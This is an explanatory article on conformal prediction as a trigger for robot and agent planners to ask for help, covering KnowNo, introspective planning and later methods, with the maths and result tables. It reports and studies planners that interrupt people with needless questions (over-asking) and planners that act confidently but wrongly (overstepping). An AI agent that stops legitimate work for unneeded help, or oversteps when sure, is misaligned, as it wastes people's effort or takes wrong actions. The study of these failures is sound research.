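# Conformal prediction as a trigger for help in sequential decision-making agents, and why it tends to over-caution

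## How conformal prediction turns a confidence score into a decision to ask for help

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's single answer into a set of candidate answers, which contains the true one at a rate the user picks in advance, such as 90% of the time. It works with any model because it treats the model's stated confidence as a raw number and checks that number against examples with known answers. Robotics researchers also use it to decide when a machine that acts step by step should stop and ask for help. These triggers tend to catch most of the moments that call for help, but they also tend to interrupt at many other moments, and researchers disagree about why.

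Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik described the first version of conformal prediction in 1998. In 2002, Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the "split" version, which needs less computation and is the one most people now use. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in their 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, trace the central idea to the theory of random sequences that Vovk studied under Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow. In that theory, an item is atypical if a short computer program can single it out from the rest of its sequence. A conformal score similarly measures how out of place a candidate answer looks.

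### An agent that may stop and ask

Sequential decision-making agents choose one action at a time. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) studies a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. A step is one cycle of observing, running the model, decoding its output into a short stretch of motion and executing that motion. An episode is the full sequence of steps on one task. The same terms apply to a software agent, whose step might be a single command.

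A help trigger is the rule that makes the agent stop and ask a person or a stronger model for help before it acts. Each firing is an intervention, and the intervention rate is the share of steps (or episodes) in which the trigger fires. The trigger is wrong when it does not fire and the agent is about to fail, or when it fires and the agent would have succeeded alone. Recall is the share of cases needing help that the trigger flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that needed help. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases not needing help that the trigger flags.

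An over-cautious trigger has high recall but many false alarms, which make the robot less autonomous. If the robot stops at most of its steps, someone has to stand by for the whole task, so using the robot may save that person little work.

A baseline tested by Karli and colleagues shows how often a conformal trigger can ask for help unnecessarily. They built the trigger on entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs, and calibrated it to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. An expert marked a step as needing help if the robot's next action would not advance the task, a judgement they acknowledge is partly subjective. On test data of the same kind as the calibration data, the trigger caught 82% of the steps that needed help, close to its target. But only 32% of the steps it flagged needed help, and it classified only 48% of all steps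 correctly. These averages imply that roughly 27% of steps needed help, while the trigger fired at nearly 70% of all steps and about 64% of those that didn't need help. If it had fired at every step, about 27% of the flagged steps would have needed help.

### From calibration scores to a set of options

That baseline compares one uncertainty number per step with a threshold. Whether the threshold is calibrated on failures or on successes determines which error it limits. In the original setting, the agent instead has a short list of candidate actions at each step, and the model gives each action a confidence score. Split conformal prediction then works as follows.

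1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly a candidate answer fits the input according to the model. The usual choice is one minus the model's confidence, so that a higher score means a worse fit.
2. Collect N examples with known answers that played no part in training the model. This is the calibration set. For each example, compute the score of the true answer.
3. Choose an error level ε, the share of misses one is willing to tolerate. Sort the N scores from small to large and take the ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
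4. For a new input, score every candidate and keep all those at or below the threshold. What remains is the prediction set.

With N = 19 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, which is also the second largest. A single calibration example, on which the model did nearly its worst, therefore sets the threshold for every input the agent will meet, including easy ones.

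The N+1 corrects for small samples. With ten calibration examples and ε = 0.1, the formula sets the threshold at the tenth smallest score, and a new correct answer would pass 10 times in 11, or 91% of the time. With the ninth smallest score as the threshold, nine of the ten known answers would pass, but a new one would pass only 9 times in 11, or 82% of the time. With fewer than nine examples, the formula gives a rank beyond the end of the list, so the threshold is infinite, every candidate stays, and an agent with more than one option asks every time.

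Conformal prediction produces a set of options, and a rule for acting on that set has to be added. In the KnowNo planner, introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), the robot acts if exactly one option is in the set and asks a person otherwise. One of the paper's examples is the instruction to put the bowl in the microwave. Suppose the model lists four actions with confidences of 0.62, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.08. Each action's score is one minus its confidence, so the scores are 0.38, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.92. If the calibration threshold is 0.85, an action needs a confidence of at least 0.15 to be in the set. Two actions qualify, so the robot asks. If calibration had gone better and the threshold were 0.75, an action would need a confidence of at least 0.25, so only the first would qualify and the robot would act.

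The first option has the same confidence in both cases, so whether the agent asks for help depends on whether the runner-up clears the cut-off. The same scores can produce a useful question or a false alarm. The question is useful if there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. It is a false alarm if there is only one bowl and the 0.20 belongs to an action that no sensible person would have meant.

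Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that the rule is equivalent to running a statistical test on each candidate. The test excludes a candidate only if its score would be very unusual for a true answer. With N = 19 and ε = 0.1, it excludes a candidate when at most one of the nineteen true calibration answers scored as badly or worse. The test therefore favors keeping candidates, and an agent that acts only when one remains has to rule out all the others.

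### Why the true answer is in the set often enough

Coverage is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the true answer. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage of at least 1−ε, assuming only that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable. So are cards drawn from a shuffled deck, even though each draw changes what is left. The successive steps of an episode generally are not, because what the robot sees at step five depends on what it did at step four.

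Let S be the score of the true answer to the new input. The agent does not know S when it has to choose, but the argument depends only on its rank. Under exchangeability, every ordering of the N calibration scores and S is equally likely. If there are no ties, S therefore has probability 1/(N+1) of holding each rank, from smallest to largest.

Now write k for ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉ and assume that k is at most N. The true answer is in the set exactly when S is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. If S has rank r in the full list, then r−1 calibration scores lie below it, so the condition holds exactly when r ≤ k. That covers k of the N+1 equally likely ranks:

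coverage = k/(N+1) ≥ 1−ε.

Rounding up adds less than one to (N+1)(1−ε), so ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉/(N+1) is also less than 1−ε + 1/(N+1). For N = 19 and ε = 0.1, it equals 18/20, or 90%.

For a single decision, the upper bound on coverage rules out the most obvious explanation for over-caution, that the method covers the true answer far more often than requested. Under exchangeability and without ties, coverage with 400 calibration examples exceeds the requested level by at most a quarter of a percentage point. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates point out that, given the chosen score, the sets are no larger than they need to be to make up for the model's errors.

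When scores can tie, the lower bound on coverage still holds, but the upper bound rises by the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. In the extreme case, a model gives every option the same confidence every time, so all scores are equal, every option passes the threshold, coverage is 100% and the agent always asks for help. Adding a little random noise to the scores breaks the ties and restores the original upper bound.

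### What the bound leaves open

The proof uses only the ranks of the model's scores, so the guarantee holds however poor the model is. For the same reason, the guarantee is little indication of how useful the sets are. If the scores of four options are pure noise, independent of one another and of the truth, and ε = 0.1 with a large calibration set, each option passes about 90% of the time. The true answer is in the set at the guaranteed rate, but the average set holds 3.6 of the four options. Exactly one option survives in fewer than one step in 200, so the agent asks for help at almost every step.

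Conformal prediction sets the threshold using only the scores of true answers, so it doesn't limit how many wrong options also pass. A model that is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones will let more wrong options through, so the agent will ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with one that was biased towards certain answer letters, the plans' success rate stayed at 0.87, above the target of 0.85, but the robot's rate of asking for help rose from 0.67 to 0.86.

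Coverage is also an average over inputs, so statisticians call it marginal. Conditional coverage is stronger and requires the rate to hold for each kind of input, or even for each single input. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Sets that always contain the truth for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage. Angelopoulos warns in a comment on Jessica's blog post *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?* that "you're allowed to trade off errors in any part of the space". For a household robot, the two groups might be plain and ambiguous instructions. If 80% of instructions are plain, coverage of 95% on those and 70% on the ambiguous ones still averages 90%.

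Conditional coverage, which must hold at every single input, is impractical to guarantee in full generality. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees conditional coverage of 1−ε for every data distribution must include each candidate answer, however absurd, with probability at least 1−ε. With four options and ε = 0.1, the average set contains at least 3.6 options, so the agent asks for help on at least 86% of its steps. A weaker guarantee is possible if inputs are sorted into a few groups fixed beforehand, each with its own threshold and enough calibration examples to compute it.

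The coverage guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, so the coverage that any particular set yields on future cases varies around the target. With 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 90%, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%. With 19 examples, the standard deviation is more than six percentage points. A designer who wants assurance about the calibration set in hand has to run the procedure at a somewhat lower error level, which makes the prediction sets larger and the agent ask for help more often.

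In the statistical literature, an efficient conformal method is one that produces small sets, but for an agent that may ask for help, efficiency means few interventions. Smaller sets on average don't always mean fewer interventions. Suppose one agent is left with two options at half of its steps and a single option at the rest. Its average set size is 1.5, and it asks half the time. Another is left with four options at a fifth of its steps and a single option at the rest. Its average set size is larger, at 1.6, yet it asks only 20% of the time. Ren and colleagues define minimal help by the average number of options put to the person, and under the further assumption that the model's confidences are true probabilities, their sets are the smallest possible on that measure. They leave lowering the intervention rate directly, by producing as many one-option sets as possible, to future work.

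## The case for conformal triggers: a guaranteed success rate with little help

A conformal trigger lets a user choose a success rate, and the robot asks for as much help as it needs to reach that rate. Ren and colleagues, from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, made this case in 2023 with KnowNo, which they believe was the first use of conformal prediction in language-based planning. They wanted the robot to ask often enough to succeed at the chosen rate, but no more than that rate requires. They prove that KnowNo meets the first goal under stated assumptions, but their argument for the second is weaker.

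### Planning as a multiple-choice test

A language model that plans for a robot writes the next action as a sentence. The probability it assigns to that sentence is a poor measure of its confidence in the action. This probability is the product of the probabilities of all the sentence's tokens (words or pieces of words), so a long sentence scores low just because of its length. Two wordings of the same action can also get quite different scores.

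KnowNo avoids both problems by turning planning into a multiple-choice question. The language model reads a description of the scene, the user's instruction and a few worked examples, and writes four candidate actions that differ in meaning. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list. The model must answer with a single letter, and its probabilities for the five letters are used as the confidences. The robot then acts or asks for help, depending on how many options reach the calibrated cut-off.

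The choice of score strongly affects how often the robot asks for help. In simulated tabletop tasks, Ren and colleagues calibrated letter probabilities and sentence probabilities at the same error level. When instructions used odd names for things, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, the robot asked in 18% of trials with letter probabilities and 32% with sentence probabilities. When instructions were vague about numbers ("a few blocks"), which is where the candidate sentences varied most in length, it asked in 79% and 100% of trials, respectively.

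Asking a person also turns coverage into success. If the right action is in the set, either the robot takes it without help or the person picks it from the list. If the right answer is the fifth option, the person tells the robot what to do. If the set lacks the right answer, the robot may act wrongly, or the person may see that no listed action is right and halt it. The plan therefore fails only when the set lacks the right answer, and conformal prediction keeps the rate of such sets to at most ε.

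This argument assumes that the person answers faithfully, that the text description captures the scene, and that the robot can carry out the action it chooses. The last assumption did not always hold when a mobile robot fetched, stored and threw away objects in an office kitchen. Its plans were right 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but it completed only 76% of the tasks. The low-level controller, which turns the chosen action into motion, succeeded about 86% of the time.

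### From one decision to a whole plan

Since the steps of a plan are not exchangeable, KnowNo treats a whole task as one example. For each calibration task, someone labels the right action at every step, and the robot moves on as if it had taken that action. The plan's confidence is the model's lowest confidence in any of the right actions. If the three right actions in a plan had confidences of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the plan's confidence is 0.4 and its nonconformity score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

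The steps within a task can depend on one another in any way, because each task contributes only one score, the lowest confidence among its right actions. The tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution, so their scores are exchangeable and the ranking argument for a single decision still applies. With probability at least 1−ε, a new task's score is at or above the cut-off.

At run time, the robot can't compute that lowest confidence, because it has not reached the later steps. It doesn't have to. Write c for the cut-off and f(t) for the model's confidence in the right action at step t. Then

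min over t of f(t) ≥ c, exactly when f(t) ≥ c for every t.

The lowest of several numbers meets a cut-off exactly when all of them do. The robot can therefore apply the same cut-off at each step as it comes, and the resulting sets contain the whole right plan exactly when a set built from the full sequence would.

The calibration tasks include only situations that follow from right actions, so a robot that errs at step two may face a situation at step three that resembles none of them. The guarantee still holds because the robot takes the right action, alone or after asking, whenever that action is in the set. It can first err only at a step where the set omits the right action, and that task already counts among the ε failures. The bound on coverage is therefore also a bound on failed plans. Covering every step requires a looser cut-off, since the lowest of several confidences tends to be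 lower than a typical one.

Some instructions have more than one good answer. If a person asks for a soda and there is a Coke and a Sprite on the table, either will do. In such cases, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable option the model is most confident in, so that the prediction set contains at least one acceptable option at the chosen rate. But the robot asks for help whenever the set contains more than one option, even if all of them are acceptable. If Coke and Sprite both clear the cut-off, it asks needlessly, and better calibration would not prevent this.

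### The margin for an unlucky calibration set

To guard against an unlucky calibration set, KnowNo calibrates at an error level ε̂ that is stricter than the level ε the user tolerates. If no scores tie, coverage on future cases varies across random calibration sets according to a beta distribution with parameters N+1−v and v, where N is the number of calibration examples and v is (N+1)ε̂ rounded down. The designer lowers ε̂ until there is a 99% chance that coverage is at least 1−ε.

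Ren and colleagues use 400 calibration examples. For a tolerated error of 0.15, the largest v that works is 44, so ε̂ is about 0.11. The threshold is then the 357th smallest of the 400 scores, instead of the 341st that the ordinary formula gives. Average coverage is 357/401, or 89%, and the robot asks the extra questions needed to raise it from 85%. For a tolerated error of 0.25, the same calculation gives an ε̂ of about 0.20.

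This causes modest over-caution, which shrinks with more data. With 4,000 examples, a tolerated error of 0.15 would become about 0.137. Labelling 400 examples of multi-step tasks took about four hours, so labelling 4,000 would take about forty.

### The sorting trials

The main multi-step test on a real robot used an arm that sorted toy food. Each trial began with three items on a table, and the robot had to put the ones a simulated person liked on a blue plate and the rest on a green one. The instruction gave only some of the person's preferences (for instance, that they liked eggs and fruit but disliked donuts), so the robot might have to place a food that the instruction had not mentioned.

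Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which uses the same confidences without calibration. Simple Set adds options in order of confidence, highest first, until their total confidence exceeds 1−ε. They first used simulation to find the ε at which Simple Set planned as accurately as KnowNo, then ran 50 trials of each on the robot. They also give results for a robot that always takes its top option.

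| Method | ε | Plan success | Average set size | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 0.25 | 0.76 | 1.72 | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 0.42 | 0.76 | 2.04 | 72% | 100% |
| No help | – | 0.41 | – | 0% | 0% |

Help raised KnowNo's plan success rate from 0.41 to 0.76, close to its target of 0.75, though with only 50 trials the standard error is about six percentage points. Simple Set needed more questions to reach the same rate, even with its ε set to 0.42, a value nobody would know to choose in practice. With ε at 0.25, the natural choice, Simple Set asked for help at 87% of steps. This is probably the best evidence for KnowNo, because it shows that raw confidences can make a robot far more cautious than calibrated ones do.

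Even so, only 8% of KnowNo's trials ran without interruption, while the robot that never asked for help planned correctly in 41%. If the two groups of trials were comparable, then in at least about a third of trials KnowNo asked one or more questions even though the robot's own top choices would have completed the plan. Some of those questions were still reasonable. The robot had to guess at preferences nobody had told it, and with two plates a guess is often right by luck. A person would usually rather answer a question than rely on a lucky guess.

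A high intervention rate can also be correct. In another test, a two-armed robot received only instructions that were ambiguous by design, and it asked for help in 92% of cases. Separating good questions from needless ones requires knowing which tasks were ambiguous. Ren and colleagues report how often the robot asked and how often it succeeded, but not its over-ask rate, which is how often it is unsure when the task is unambiguous. Later researchers measured this rate.

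### Small sets and few questions

The claim that KnowNo needs minimal help rests on a theorem by Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*. Let p(y|x) be the true probability that y is the right answer to input x. Among all ways of forming sets with coverage of at least 1−ε, the one with the smallest average size keeps every y for which p(y|x) ≥ t, with one threshold t for all inputs. (The theorem assumes that the probabilities do not bunch up at the threshold.)

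Each option kept in a prediction set adds one to the set's size and p(y|x) to coverage. The sets are therefore smallest on average when they keep the most probable options across all inputs, adding them in order of probability until they reach the required coverage. KnowNo's sets have this form, with the model's confidence in place of the true probability.

That substitution is the first weak point, because the guarantee of small sets, unlike the guarantee of success, depends on the quality of the confidences. Ren and colleagues suggest that the confidences of language models trained on large amounts of data may be close to true probabilities. GPT-3.5 is a counterexample. It favoured D and E over A and B although the options were in random order, and this bias raised the rate of asking to 86%. Its sets held 2.5 options on average.

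Plans of several steps raise a further problem, because the theorem requires a threshold on the probability of the whole plan. If the robot's surroundings respond predictably, that probability is the product of the step probabilities, but KnowNo uses the minimum, which can rank plans differently. For example, a plan with step probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 has a minimum of 0.5 and a product of 0.125, while a plan with 0.4, 1 and 1 has a minimum and product of 0.4. The minimum ranks the first plan higher, although the second is more than three times as likely to be right. The theorem therefore does not show that KnowNo's multi-step sets are the smallest possible, even if every confidence is accurate. A threshold on the product would not reduce to one fixed cut-off per step, so KnowNo gives up some efficiency for sets that the robot can build as it goes.

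Even sets with the smallest possible average size need not give the fewest questions, because a low average can go with many interruptions. Sadinle and colleagues show that such sets are sometimes empty. An empty set lowers the average, but a robot left with no options has to stop just as it does with three.

In one comparison from the kitchen trials, smaller sets did not lead to fewer questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with a version trained to follow instructions, the average set shrank from 2.22 options to 1.86, but the robot still asked for help in 67% of cases. The new model had mostly cut down sets of three or four options, and a set that shrinks from four to two still triggers a question.

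The two measures generally disagree when there are more than two options. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016), in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*, prove that the score that minimizes average set size then differs from the one that minimizes the share of sets with several options. They give an example with three answers whose true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an error level of 0.2. The sets with the smallest average size always contain just the first two answers. Coverage is 80%, the average size is 2, and a robot would ask every time. Showing the top answer alone in a random 40% of cases and all three answers in the other 60% also gives 80% coverage, since 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. The average size rises to 2.2, but the robot asks only 60% of the time.

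The alternative works because once the robot has decided to interrupt someone, a longer list doesn't add another interruption. A list of every option also always includes the right one, so the whole allowance for error goes to decisions the robot makes alone. KnowNo uses part of its allowance on cases where the robot asks a person but fails anyway because its short list lacks the right action.

Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, built a practical score on this idea. It aims to minimise

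P(more than one option) + λ × (average set size),

where a larger λ puts more weight on short lists. At λ = 0, the robot would act if its top confidence were high enough and otherwise show every option. As λ grows without limit, the sets become those that KnowNo's score gives. They tested several versions with the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, with a coverage target of 95%. KnowNo's score left several options on 67.5% of the questions, with an average of 2.43 options. A compromise value of λ cut the share to 58.7% and raised the average to 2.48. At λ = 0, the share was 54.4% and the average 2.63.

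These results come from single decisions on exam questions, with no robot involved, but they indicate the rough size of the effect. Choosing the score to reduce interruptions removed about a fifth of them. The rest remained because the model could not separate the right answer from the others well enough to meet a 95% target. How much longer lists matter also depends on the number of options. In the same paper's test on images with 1,000 possible labels, the average set at λ = 0 held about 249 labels for one of the models, which would be useless as a question to a person.

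### What later work has changed

Ren and colleagues hoped that later versions of KnowNo would account for errors in perception, low-level control and the person's answers. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) address low-level control in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their robot samples several motions from its control policy, and a learned model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model then describes these outcomes and chooses among the descriptions and "none of the above". If only one motion remains in the prediction set, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to step in and correct the motion, and later trains on that correction. Unlike KnowNo's rule, this trigger distinguishes a quick question from a correction that takes the person more effort.

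Yuan and colleagues also calibrate on whole sequences, but they treat multiple acceptable options in the opposite way, calibrating on the one with the lowest confidence so that the set tends to include them all. This deliberately makes the robot ask more often. One of KnowNo's kitchen examples shows why someone might want that, since a robot that asks less may be guessing more. Asked to put a soda in "the drawer" when there were two, the robot chose the top one without asking. That happened to be what the person meant, but Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers.

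KnowNo's proof assumes a fixed number of steps per task, but tasks differ in length. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) extends the approach to agents that follow spoken-style directions through buildings, where one route may take many more steps than another. It too keeps only the worst score from each episode, but first divides each step's score by two minus the model's top confidence. This loosens the cut-off at steps where that confidence is low. Across 300 random splits of the data, the share of episodes in which the sets contained every right action was on average within 0.2 percentage points of the target. This share was lower when the test buildings differed from those used for calibration. An operator can also let the agent proceed with, say, two options left, which reduces interruptions but abandons the rule that the agent acts alone only when one option remains.

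Other successors to KnowNo try to improve the model's confidence estimates. *LBAP* (2024) describes KnowNo as a basic baseline and adds an estimate of whether each action is feasible, to bring the model's confidence closer to its chance of success. Another option is fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, but when Ren and colleagues tried it on GPT-3, the model overfitted even with thousands of examples.

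*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) had more success with a small model, Gemma3-1B, on a simpler problem, a grid world in which the agent has six possible actions. Like KnowNo, it calibrates on the lowest confidence in the sequence, and it adds a penalty during training. The penalty applies when both the right action and the strongest wrong action clear the cut-off, because the agent would then ask for help despite having the right answer. At a target of 95%, the original model needed help at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning cut this to 12.7% of steps, and adding the penalty cut it to 9.7%. The penalty also raised the share of missions that the agent planned without asking for help from 41.2% to 49.8%.

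Both fine-tuned planners got 98.7% of missions right, well above the target, perhaps because several plans can complete a mission while calibration accepts only the labelled one. The penalty reduced requests for help most when the target was less strict. At a target of 85%, it cut them from 3.7% of steps to 1.0%, but at 96% only from 14.4% to 13.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning produced by far the largest reduction, and it did so by making the model better at the task, without changing the calibration procedure.

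## The view that weak confidence scores cause the needless questions

The benefit of fine-tuning fits a broader view that the coverage guarantee is sound and most needless questions arise because the model's confidence scores poorly separate right options from wrong ones. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) make the fullest case for this view in *Introspective Planning*, arguing that if the model reasons badly, a conformal planner may have to offer irrelevant or even unsafe options to keep its success rate up.

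### How a few bad scores affect every task

A conformal planner applies the same confidence cut-off to every task, and that cut-off depends on the right answers that the model rated lowest in calibration. With KnowNo's 400 calibration tasks and a tolerated error of 0.15, the cut-off is the 44th-lowest confidence that the model gave to a right answer. Suppose the model gives the right answer at least 0.6 on 340 tasks, but on the other 60 its confidence in the right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. The cut-off is then about 0.22, so the robot asks for help whenever a second option reaches that level. This can happen even on an easy task where the right answer has 0.7 and a wrong one has 0.25.

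If only 30 of the tasks were hard, the 44th-lowest confidence would be at least 0.6. Confidences add up to one, so two options could not both reach that cut-off, and the robot would stop only when no option reached it.

A low cut-off causes needless questions on easy tasks only if the model also gives wrong options enough confidence to reach it. If the model gave the right answer a confidence of 0.99 on every easy task, a cut-off of 0.22 would cause no needless questions on those tasks.

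The small planner in Wang and colleagues' CoFineLLM experiments is the extreme case. Before fine-tuning, it put high confidence on a wrong action for every question in the validation set. The right actions got little confidence, so the cut-off had to be very low, and all six actions stayed in the set at every step. Wang and colleagues also tried a training loss from image classification that directly penalises large sets. It had no effect, because small adjustments to the model barely change that loss when confidences are close to 0 or 1. Training worked only when the loss included a term that rewards confidence in the right action.

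Sharper confidence scores can make prediction sets larger. *Conformal Correction for Efficiency May Be at Odds with Entropy* (2025) describes an image classifier with 100 possible labels whose predictions kept getting sharper in training after its accuracy had levelled off. During that period, the average prediction set grew from 17.3 labels to 58.6. The experiment used a different nonconformity score from KnowNo's, but the likely reason applies to both. When a model grows more confident without becoming more accurate, it gives the right answer even less confidence in the cases it gets wrong, and calibration has to compensate by loosening the threshold for every input.

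### Counting needless questions

Liang and colleagues warn that the help rate alone can mislead, because a planner that rarely asks may be guessing. The success rate, meanwhile, doesn't penalize irrelevant options in the prediction set. They imagine a robot that is supposed to bring a soda and whose prediction set holds Coke, Sprite and an apple. The robot scores well because the set contains what the person wants and the robot asks, even though an apple isn't a soda and shouldn't be one of the choices.

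They therefore introduced several new measures, including the over-ask rate. The overstep rate is how often the planner is wrong when it is sure. The exact set rate is the share of tasks in which the planner's set matches the valid options exactly.

Their planner tries to improve the model's reasoning before calibration. For each of 400 training tasks, the language model writes candidate actions, is given the ones a person marked as valid, and explains why they are valid. The software stores each explanation with a numerical summary of the task's instruction. For a new instruction, it retrieves the three most similar tasks and adds their explanations to the prompt, and the model reasons about the new task along the same lines. In the direct version, the model then lists the options it considers valid. The conformal version uses letter probabilities and a calibrated cut-off, as KnowNo does.

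The main test used household tasks with safety hazards, such as a metal bowl that should not go into a microwave. It had 400 tasks for calibration and 200 for testing, and the conformal planners had a success target of 85%. Liang and colleagues ran it on GPT-3.5 and on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, so the absolute numbers are out of date. The plain prompting method in the table below shows the model a few examples and has it list the valid options without calibration.

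| Model | Planner | Success | Help rate | Over-ask | Overstep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | KnowNo | 84.5% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 27.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Plain prompting | 69.5% | 57.0% | 20.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Introspective, conformal | 85.0% | 71.5% | 9.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Introspective, direct | 91.0% | 69.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Plain prompting | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% |
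| GPT-4 Turbo | Introspective, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Introspective, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The four conformal rows are the best evidence that weak confidence scores cause the needless questions. Success stays between 84.5% and 87.5%, as calibration should ensure, while the over-ask rate ranges from 6.4% to 88.5%. A better model reduced over-asking at the same success rate, and better reasoning reduced it much further. Liang and colleagues also found that the introspective planner had a higher confidence cut-off than KnowNo, as we would expect if weak scores were the cause.

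The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the introspective planner had 400 labelled tasks to learn from in addition to the calibration set. The labels seem to matter, because under conformal calibration the introspective planner over-asked much less often than another planner in the study that lacked them. That planner retrieved reasoning the model had written without seeing the valid options.

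The help rate was misleading, as Liang and colleagues feared. On GPT-4 Turbo, plain prompting and the conformal introspective planner both asked for help in 63% of tasks, but in the cases where each was confident, plain prompting was wrong 36.2% of the time and the planner 21.6%.

The results for plain prompting on GPT-4 Turbo also weaken the case for conformal triggers, because it came within two points of KnowNo's success rate with less than a tenth of the over-asking. On GPT-3.5, its success rate dropped to 69.5%, while KnowNo stayed near its target but asked a needless question on almost nine in ten unambiguous tasks. Plain prompting gives the user no way to set a target success rate.

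### Too cautious and too bold at once

On GPT-4 Turbo, KnowNo was unsure in half of the unambiguous tasks and wrong in a third of the cases where it was sure (the overstep rate). It could have both faults because it was sure in at most 45 of the 200 tasks, and the overstep rate counts only those. It therefore overstepped at most 16 times, compared with up to 27 times for plain prompting, so its extra questions did prevent some wrong actions.

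A single cut-off can't prevent the remaining misses without causing many more questions. Suppose the model gives a wrong action 0.95 and the right one 0.02. The cut-off would have to fall to 0.02 to keep the right action in the set, which would add many wrong options to the sets for other tasks. Marginal coverage doesn't require this, because it limits only the overall share of misses. The misses it allows can fall on tasks where the model is confidently wrong, while the planner asks too many questions elsewhere.

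The obvious remedy is to require the same coverage for every kind of task, though guaranteeing it for every single input is impractical. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked whether a weaker requirement would be achievable, namely coverage of 1−ε within every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases, however arbitrarily the group is defined.

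There is a blunt way to meet this demand. Lower the overall miss rate to εδ. The misses within a group are some of all the misses, so a group with a share of at least δ has a miss rate of at most

εδ / δ = ε.

With a tolerated error of 15% and groups that make up at least 20% of cases, the planner would need overall coverage of 97% instead of 85%. Barber and colleagues prove, for predictions of a numerical quantity, that no method can do essentially better than this if it has to work for every data distribution. This is because one possible group contains only the cases the model gets wrong, and a finite sample can't rule that group out.

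The prospects are better if the designer protects only a limited collection of groups, such as cases that resemble one another. Barber and colleagues give a method for this, and how well it works depends on how complex the collection is. Separate cut-offs for plain and ambiguous instructions could reduce both faults, since the hard cases would no longer lower the cut-off for easy ones. However, the robot would have to recognise an ambiguous instruction before choosing the cut-off, which is what the trigger is meant to help it do.

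### What calibration still costs with better scores

Better reasoning did not remove the performance loss from calibration. With the same retrieved explanations on GPT-4 Turbo, the direct planner never over-asked and overstepped in 3.8% of the cases where it was sure, while the conformal planner had an over-asking rate of 6.4% and an overstepping rate of 21.6%. Liang and colleagues list this "significant performance gap" as a limitation of their work and describe conformal prediction as the more conservative choice.

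Part of the gap comes from the 85% calibration target, which sets the cut-off so that the planner may miss about as often as the user allows, even if the model could do better. A stricter target would reduce overstepping but increase the number of questions. If the conformal planner had been calibrated to match the direct planner's 96.5% success rate, it would probably have over-asked in more than 6.4% of unambiguous tasks.

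The two versions also prompt the model differently. The direct planner has the model list all valid options, whereas the conformal planner has it pick the best one and then builds a list from the letter probabilities. If two options are equally valid, they split the probability, so even a perfect model gives the right answer no more than about 0.5. This lowers the cut-off regardless of the model's quality.

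Liang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by having the model rate each combination of options as a candidate for the full list of valid ones. This method fits ambiguous tasks better in principle, but its predictions were so conservative that the simpler version worked better.

### Scores that start from what the person may want

Yuan and colleagues also work on the confidences before calibrating them. In their method, called Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering, the vision-language model's confidence in each possible motion, and in "none of the above", comes from three queries. The model lists the intentions that could lie behind the instruction, estimates how likely each one is, and then estimates how likely each option is to be right under each intention. The confidence in an option y is

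P(y) = Σ P(y | θ) × P(θ | instruction),

where the sum runs over the possible intentions θ.

One of their examples is a request to put a block in the hole on the person's dominant-hand side, when every motion the robot has sampled leads to the right-hand hole. When queried directly, the model heavily favours that hole. Suppose it instead starts with a 0.7 probability that the person is right-handed and 0.3 that they are left-handed, and under each intention gives 0.95 to the option that fits and 0.05 to the other. The right-hand hole then gets 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, and "none of the above" gets 0.32. With a cut-off of 0.3, both stay in the set and the robot asks which hole the person means. If the person answers the left one, only "none of the above" should remain, and the robot requests a correction.

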